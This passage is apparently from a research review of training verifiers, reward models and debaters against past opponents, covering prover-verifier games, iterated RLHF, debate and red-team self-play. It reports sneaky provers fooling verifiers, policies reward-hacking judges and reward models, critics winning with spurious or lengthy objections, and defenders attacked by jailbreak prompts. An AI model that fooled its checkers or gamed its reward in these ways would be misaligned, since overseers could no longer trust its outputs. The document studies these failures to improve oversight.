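Attackers generally needed more steps to succeed as the five rounds went on, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. Size here means the verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's. At a size of 0.01, no attack succeeded within the 8,000-step limit after round 0. At 0.001, two of the three kinds of attacker kept succeeding until round 4.

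The failed attacks show only that 8,000 steps were not enough, since an attacker can make no progress for a long time and then succeed, as one did in Go. Kirchner and colleagues describe their tests as far from complete.

The verifier also chose the solution it rated highest from a set of the helpful prover's solutions, half of them correct. Its choice was correct more often in later rounds. But each verifier judged the prover from its own round, so the improvement could come partly from clearer solutions.

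### When the verifiers did not keep improving

Training went much the same way for verifiers with relative sizes from 0.001 to about 0.016. At 0.0001, training was unstable, and the provers were weak and wrote solutions that were hard to follow, including one that answered a question about a father's age in dollars.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to it. They don't rule out that better training settings would have fixed the problem at both extremes.

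The prover's reward also mattered. In another version, the prover got a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role, and otherwise got the verifier's score. The number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues think that the two roles developed different writing styles under this reward. The verifier could then do well in training by recognising the sneaky style, without learning to check the maths. To test this, they trained a very small network to tell which role had written a solution. Under the original reward, it succeeded almost perfectly by the end of the first round but performed close to chance throughout the last. Under the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart. Adding more old provers to the mixture wouldn't solve this if the same feature revealed the role in all their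 solutions.

A simpler version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for its score. This resembles ordinary training on human feedback, which trains a model to score highly on a reward model. The prover generally took longer to start exploiting the verifier in later rounds, although robustness fell at one point for the verifier of size 0.001. Robustness to the other two kinds of attack rose in some rounds but not in others.

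### Whether people found the solutions easier to check

In the main human test, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments after excluding four people who did no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct.

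The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, which suggests that the errors were getting subtler. But the pilot had only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or learning may have changed their accuracy regardless of the solutions. GPT-4's ratings offer some support. In later rounds, it rated the average part of a sneaky solution as more valid, but still rated the worst part very low.

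Two other findings have the same weakness because their human results also came from the pilot. They concern the verifier as large as the prover and the version without roles, where people's accuracy didn't change significantly over the rounds.

### How much the old solutions helped

Kirchner and colleagues never trained a verifier on the latest prover's solutions alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of including solutions from earlier provers. Verifiers could have become more robust because they kept seeing old errors, or because each new prover supplied subtler ones. A useful comparison would keep the number of solutions the same and vary only how many earlier provers they came from. Since every verifier starts afresh, one trained only on the latest solutions would retain nothing about earlier provers' exploits.

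Kirchner and colleagues also tuned the shares of the mixture, which were the main setting they adjusted. They chose the shares at relative size 0.001, based on whether robustness increased from round to round, so some of the increase at that size may reflect the selection. They reused the same shares at the other sizes, which makes the results at 0.01 better evidence that the method works. They don't report how the rejected mixtures performed, which might have helped show how much the history mattered.

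### The cost of a longer history

In this game, a developer can save an old prover's solutions and never run the prover again, because a solution doesn't depend on the verifier's reaction. A hundred thousand solutions of 2,000 characters each take up about 200 megabytes, far less than the weights of one large language model. In StarCraft, by contrast, an old opponent has to respond to what the learner does, so its network has to run in every game.

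The verifier's training time doesn't grow either, because Kirchner and colleagues keep the number of solutions per problem constant. But each prover's share shrinks as they add provers. The table shows what each share would be if 60 solutions per problem were split equally among all provers, including the base model.

| Round | Provers in the mixture | Solutions from each | Incorrect solutions from each |
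| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

If a third of the newest prover's incorrect solutions contain a new kind of error, the verifier's training data includes about five examples of it per problem in round 1 and only one in round 9. This may not matter much when there are tens of thousands of problems, but it makes rare errors harder to learn. Keeping 30 solutions from every prover would avoid the dilution, but round 9 would then need 300 solutions per problem, and the ten rounds together would need 1,650 instead of 600.

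The method also needs a known answer for every training problem. Without one, a developer can't label solutions for the verifier or reward the prover for playing its role. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are hard or expensive to obtain.

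Training for clarity also limited the gain in accuracy. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as a prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest that the estimate may be too pessimistic, because one model could work out the answer without having to be clear, and another could then write it up for checking.

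### A separate model to write the explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, and in its sneaky role it had access to the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

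Kim and Lee also trained their verifier on past opponents. They stored the translators' outputs from every round and reset the models each round, as Kirchner and colleagues did, but weighted round i in proportion to 2^i. The newest translators always supply just over half of the data, and each older round's share roughly halves with every new round. This avoids diluting new errors but lets old ones fade quickly. By round 8, the first five rounds (0 to 4) supply only 6% of the data, compared with 56% in an equal mixture. In terms of fictitious play, the step size stays near one half instead of shrinking to zero, so the usual convergence theorem wouldn't apply.

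After eight rounds, the translator answered 56.9% of 1,024 test problems correctly, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. This close match is weak evidence about the verifier, because the reward required the translator to copy the solver's answer. Kim and Lee reproduced the ordinary prover-verifier game with their models, and its prover answered only 22.3% correctly.

The reproduction also lost far more accuracy than the original experiment. Kim and Lee changed several details and stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have been another main cause of the loss.

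There is little evidence that the solutions became clearer. Kim and Lee say that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them with people. They show training curves for only the first two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer to succeed in the second.

One of their examples is less encouraging. In the problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. In round 8, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and answers 126. Both solutions show the same working, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which is right.

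Kim and Lee did not test other mixtures, so their experiment doesn't isolate the value of the history either.

### Reward models retrained on several rounds of feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback provides a closer test of old data. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and a language model then trains to get high scores from it. The language model often learns to produce responses that score well without being better, a problem called over-optimisation. One remedy is to collect new preferences on the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat, which gives the reward model a job similar to the verifier's.

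In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways of using the preferences from earlier rounds. They ran four rounds with 1,000 new comparisons in each. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the quality of the responses by its standard.

| Data for the reward model | Comparisons in round 4 | Result |
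| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than one round of training |
| Equal sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best |

Pooling all the data reduced over-optimisation the most, and the ranking was already the same in round 2. But by round 4, the pooled reward model was training on four times as much data as the others. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that more data reduces over-optimisation, so the extra data could explain most of the pooled model's advantage.

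Using samples of equal size separates the effect of history from that of the amount of data, a comparison the prover-verifier experiments lack. At the same size, a mixture of all four rounds was only slightly better than the latest round alone. This suggests that the older rounds helped mainly by adding more data, at least in this small experiment with a 410-million-parameter language model.

All three methods avoided the collapse that happened after a single round, when the language model moved far from its starting point and the quality of its responses fell sharply. None removed over-optimisation completely, and most gains levelled off after three rounds. Pooling also lengthens reward-model training. Over four rounds, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds' worth of comparisons, while the other methods process four, although all use the same number of new human judgments.

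In these comparisons, the language model restarted from its original weights each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's model, using the equal sample, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Kirchner and colleagues also reset their prover, so their results may depend partly on resetting too.

Wolf and colleagues also trained the language model on the average score from all the reward models so far, which is equivalent on average to drawing one of them at random for each response. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging was not significantly better than using only the latest one. With 160 million parameters, it improved results substantially and came close to pooling the data by round 4. Training the prover against old verifiers might therefore be worth testing too, although it requires running all of them during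 training.

### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining on the latest model's outputs can also go wrong. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model and the resulting data reinforce those errors. In a simulation with a known goal, the policy moved towards the goal and then drifted away. Each of the 4,000 iterations added five outputs, and the reward model trained on the latest 50, so each output stayed in the training data for only ten iterations.

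Gauthier and colleagues varied the size of this memory and the capacity of the reward model. They found the collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true goal. A longer history can't fully fix that. Similarly, more examples may not help a verifier that is too weak to follow the maths.

Their own remedy adjusts the policy's reward to account for how each output would change the reward model, without using old opponents. This discourages the policy from exploiting scores that are too high. In a test with a one-billion-parameter language model, a version with access to the true preferences won 63% of comparisons against standard retraining, ignoring ties. A version that estimated the adjustment from successive reward models won 55%.

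Pooling can preserve mistakes as well as useful lessons. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its better responses to certain prompts contained the word "AI". Judges chose those responses for their quality, but the reward model also learned to favour the word. In the first round, the share of responses containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

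They then repeated the process, adding new comparisons to the old ones each time. The word spread just as fast in rounds 2 and 3, more slowly in round 4 and much less in round 5. By then, most of the new comparisons were between two responses that both contained the word, so they did not train the reward model to favour it. In the original data, 41% of comparisons were misleading because only the preferred response contained the word. These comparisons stayed in the data, but if none of the added ones had the same flaw, their share would have fallen to about 14% by round 5.

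The quality of the responses also improved more slowly in round 5. Dropping the old comparisons might not have solved the problem, because the word also spread when Hahm and colleagues selected responses with independent reward models. Those models did not favour the word, but the better responses still tended to contain it.

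## Debaters and other language-model opponents

In debate, a second model points out flaws that a verifier would have to find alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, and each model trains to win. For example, if one model recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the user's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge may not have considered.

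The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both models tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium and that self-play can find one. But they also note that two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest debater that appears by chance. Keeping old dishonest debaters as training opponents would be an obvious remedy.

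### Which opponents debaters have faced

Three experiments have trained a language model to debate against the current version of itself. Ansh Radhakrishnan described training Claude 2 this way in a 2023 update from Anthropic. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

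| Model trained | Judge | Use of earlier versions | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | Trained alongside the debater | Rating progress | Judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed | Rating progress, and reuse of old training data | Judge's accuracy rose by 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Fixed | Not used as opponents | The debater's own answers peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic |

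The first two experiments used questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. In Anthropic's version, each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The table averages the judge's accuracy over debaters of many strengths, so the rise came from training the judge. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

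Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed, so their gain came from the debaters. In each of two rounds, the current model debated itself on 1,252 questions, and one side wrote two alternative speeches at every turn. The judge's confidence at the end of the debate showed which alternative worked better. Each round produced 7,512 pairs of speeches. For the second round, they combined both sets of pairs and trained again from the starting model, so half the data came from debates between copies of the starting model.

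This preserves some history, as keeping old games did in the Go experiments, but the new debater never tries its own arguments against the old opponents.

Win rates rose with training, as they would in a transitive game. The fully trained model won 67% of debates against the average checkpoint and 82.5% against the starting model. One reason may be that the speeches hardly interacted. The judge was right in 77% of debates, but it was also right 75% of the time when the two models wrote their arguments without seeing each other's. It did just as well on debates with only one turn, where neither side could reply. If the result depends mostly on how strong each argument is by itself, a single rating roughly captures each debater's strength, and a weak debater can't beat a strong one by specialising against it. An opponent pool would then have little cycling to prevent. This could be different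 for debaters that learn to refute each other.

Kenton and colleagues used maths problems. One model played both a generator, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking), so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it for many training steps. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3% accuracy, and debate closed about 45% of the gap to that result. The steady accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, which AlphaStar's ratings also did not show.

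To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and limited critiques to 150 words. Without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long messages. Training against past opponents would probably not have fixed this. The fault was in the judge, so a generator could practise against long-winded critics indefinitely without finding a good reply.

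Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and others (2026) in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) examines whether the critic needs to improve. To simulate stronger players without training them, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the samples that scored best with the judge. Solutions selected with an ordinary critic were generally more accurate than those selected by the judge's score alone. Selecting the strongest critiques made no clear further difference.

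If this also held in training, a history of ever-stronger critics might add little beyond what one fixed critic provides. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the critics could not reason before they wrote. Sampling also can't reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and reuses on others. Arcadia Alignment considers it an open question how much improving the critic helps.

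None of these studies compared an opponent pool with training against the latest copy.

### Attackers and defenders

Red-teaming is a similar game in which an attacker writes prompts to make a defender misbehave, and the defender has to respond safely. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applies policy-space response oracles to this game. Each side keeps a growing pool of language models, and the method encourages variety by measuring how much the policies' outputs differ in meaning. Filling in the meta-game's payoff table takes a lot of compute here too, because each entry needs enough exchanges between two language models to give a reliable average.

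In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe Self-RedTeam, in which the current version of a single model plays both attacker and defender, with no pool of past opponents. The attacker rewrites prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, and a separate model classifies the results. The defender earns points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses the same number of points.

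Liu and colleagues compared this with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to four sets of adversarial prompts. Both trained versions also received some ordinary fine-tuning to preserve their conversational ability.

| Test set | Before training | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
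| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks soon handled nearly all of them, but it did worse than the self-play defender on three of the four test sets. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks when neither version had the extra fine-tuning.

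Liu and colleagues also tested the self-play defender against three automated attackers that adapt to their target. Training lowered the attackers' success rates from 76% to 66%, from 22% to 11% and from 17% to 11%, but the strongest still succeeded in most cases.

This is evidence that a changing opponent can be better than a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show whether the defender would have done better still against a mixture of current and past attackers. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Wang and others that used population-based training to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Population-based training trains several current models together, which is different from training against a history of past ones.

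### When the judge changes

The guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle assume a zero-sum game with fixed payoffs. Debate is usually close to zero-sum. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the two players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, apart from penalties for long critiques and badly formatted responses. The guarantees don't apply to cooperative systems such as the one in *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), which trains two models to pursue the same goal.

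Keeping the payoffs fixed is harder because the judge sets them, and retraining the judge can change the result of every debate, even one between policies that have not changed. A system that chooses opponents by win rate may then give too little practice against the opponents that matter.

Suppose the learner beat a stored debater 70% of the time under the old judge but would win only 40% of the time under a retrained one. With squared weighting, the debater should now have a weight of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, but a system that still uses the old win rate gives it a weight of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

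If the pool also holds nine debaters that the learner beats half the time, each of those has a weight of 0.25. The learner should face the first debater in 14% of debates, but the outdated win rate reduces that to 4%, so the learner would practise least against its hardest opponent.

With 100 stored debaters and 100 debates against each, measuring the win rates again after a change of judge would require 10,000 new debates, and each win rate would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Saved transcripts can reduce the number of new debates if the judge speaks only at the end, because the new judge can score them directly. But the learner keeps changing, so measuring its own results soon requires new debates.

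A changing judge also makes forgetting harder to detect. If the learner starts losing to an old debater, it may have lost a skill, or the new judge may prefer the old debater's style. One check is to have the new judge score debates between the old debater and an earlier checkpoint of the learner that used to win. If that checkpoint now loses too, the change of judge explains at least part of the losses.

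Freezing the judge avoids these problems but leaves weaknesses that debaters can exploit. Training the judge alongside the debaters, as Anthropic did, may correct those weaknesses. The judge could also train on debates from earlier rounds, as verifiers in prover-verifier training learn from solutions by earlier provers.

### Whether training finds strong replies

The guarantees also require each player to find something close to a best response, and trained debaters seem to fall short of this. Anthropic had debaters write up to 16 arguments and kept the one the judge found most convincing. Selecting arguments this way improved the debaters' ratings even after reinforcement learning, so the model's usual arguments were not the best it could produce.

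Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic trained with the correct answers could learn to convince the judge, but only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy and too hard to persuade. If a critic's correct objections often fail to persuade the judge, training rarely reinforces them.

Slow learning is a bigger problem for policy-space response oracles than for checkpoint replay. Policy-space response oracles need a new best response at every iteration, so slow learning can make them stop too early, whereas checkpoint replay only needs the current policy to keep improving.

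Training each best response can also take hours. One Self-RedTeam run with an 8-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours. At that rate, training ten separate policies for each side would take about 70 hours on the same hardware, not counting the games needed to estimate the meta-game's payoffs.

### Arguments missing from the pool

An opponent pool can preserve only arguments that some debater has already made. In Go, KataGo learned to beat its known adversaries but kept losing to new ones. Language gives an attacker far more ways to vary an attack, and checkpoints from one training run may all argue in much the same way.

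Arnesen and colleagues point to earlier work on obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest side builds a long, complicated case that the honest side can't rebut simply. The learner practises against such arguments only if the pool includes a debater that makes them, and even then it may find no reply that the judge can follow.

The debaters' knowledge also limits how much debate can help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming and logic problems, without training any models, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Adding a critic helped the judge in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

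Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, a hundred stored critics would add little unless at least one could spot errors that the judge misses. Elasky and colleagues also note that one proposed safety case for debate depends on assumptions about exploration as well as convergence. Training against past opponents may help with convergence, but it can't supply arguments that training never explored.

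Assigning sides gives debaters practice against misleading arguments without storing past opponents. In the short-story experiments, the model had to defend the wrong answer in half of its arguments, so it kept producing misleading arguments even as it got better at defending the truth. This reduces the risk that Irving and colleagues describe, in which honest debaters forget how to deal with dishonest ones. However, the model practices only against the misleading arguments that its current version makes.

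### Running old debaters

An old debater that has to answer new arguments must be run in every debate it takes part in, just as an old StarCraft opponent must be run in every game. Arnesen and colleagues' approach would require fewer computing resources for this, because they trained only low-rank adapters, small sets of weights added to an unchanged base model.

With their settings, an adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 340 million weights and takes up roughly 0.7 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the full model. A hundred checkpoints would need about 67 gigabytes plus one copy of the base model, instead of 1.6 terabytes. The training system could also keep the base model in memory and switch adapters between debates. Kenton and colleagues updated all the weights in their models, as did Liu and colleagues, so each of their checkpoints would be full-sized.

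Debaters in Anthropic's format don't see each other's arguments, so a developer could use even less compute by saving an old debater's arguments and never running it again. The training set had 1,586 questions with two sides each, so saving one argument per side would mean storing 3,172 arguments per checkpoint. This would not work if debaters had to reply to each other.

Using the mixture after training may also give users worse answers than the newest model would. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained model can answer a user directly, without holding a debate. If the equilibrium mixture gives an early checkpoint 20% of the weight, a developer who follows it exactly would use that checkpoint for one question in five. Deploying only the newest model avoids this but loses the guarantee, which holds only for the mixture.

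### An equilibrium need not be honest

Even a mixture that no opponent can exploit may give wrong answers, because exploitability measures success with the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that debate training needs to reach an equilibrium in which both models try to help the user. Training against past opponents can help the models reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one they reach.

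Suppose each debater can argue honestly or misleadingly, and each wins half the time when both choose the same approach. If the judge picks an honest debater over a misleading one 60% of the time, honesty is the better choice against either kind of opponent, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If the judge instead picks the misleading debater 60% of the time, the only equilibrium is for both to mislead. Fictitious play and double oracle would find the misleading equilibrium as easily as the honest one.

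If the judge picks each side half the time whatever the debaters argue, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Training against past opponents then gives the debaters no reason to prefer honesty, although they might stay honest if the starting model tends to be honest.

Theoretical work tries to design debate rules that reward honesty. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff. Real judges may apply the rules less reliably than these protocols assume. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A varied panel of judges may reduce that risk, since its members might not all make the same mistake.

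Self-RedTeam's guarantee has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe response to every prompt, but "safe" here means that the reward model scores the response as safe. If the reward model fails to detect a kind of harm, the defender can be at equilibrium and still cause it.

Kenton and colleagues influenced the outcome more directly with a word limit. It stopped the critic from winning through length, which changed which strategies succeeded. With the limit in place, training improved accuracy even when the prompt told the model to behave badly. This suggests that the rewards favoured correct solutions in their maths problems, though they may not on tasks where errors are harder to recognise.

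### Strong starting points and penalties for drift

Language models have an advantage over the programs that learned Go or StarCraft because they start training with a broad knowledge of how people argue. They may therefore need fewer stored opponents, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* suggests for learners that start from human play. Arnesen and colleagues' debater first imitated 564 speeches from human debates and 2,010 by GPT-4 Turbo, so it had some skill before it played against itself.

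Many language-model training methods, including those used by Arnesen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. This penalty resembles the pull towards a reference policy in magnetic mirror descent, which can make cycling in rock-paper-scissors die down without training against past opponents. The penalty may also reduce forgetting, because the model keeps more of the skills it began with.

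The debate runs were also short. Arnesen and colleagues trained for two rounds, and Anthropic's latest reported checkpoint came after 50 steps, so the debaters had little time to cycle or forget. An opponent pool might matter more in longer training with a weaker penalty.

A strong penalty, however, can prevent a debater from finding a best response far from its starting point, and every checkpoint in the pool will have the same limitation. An outside attacker trained without the penalty may find arguments that none of the stored debaters would make.
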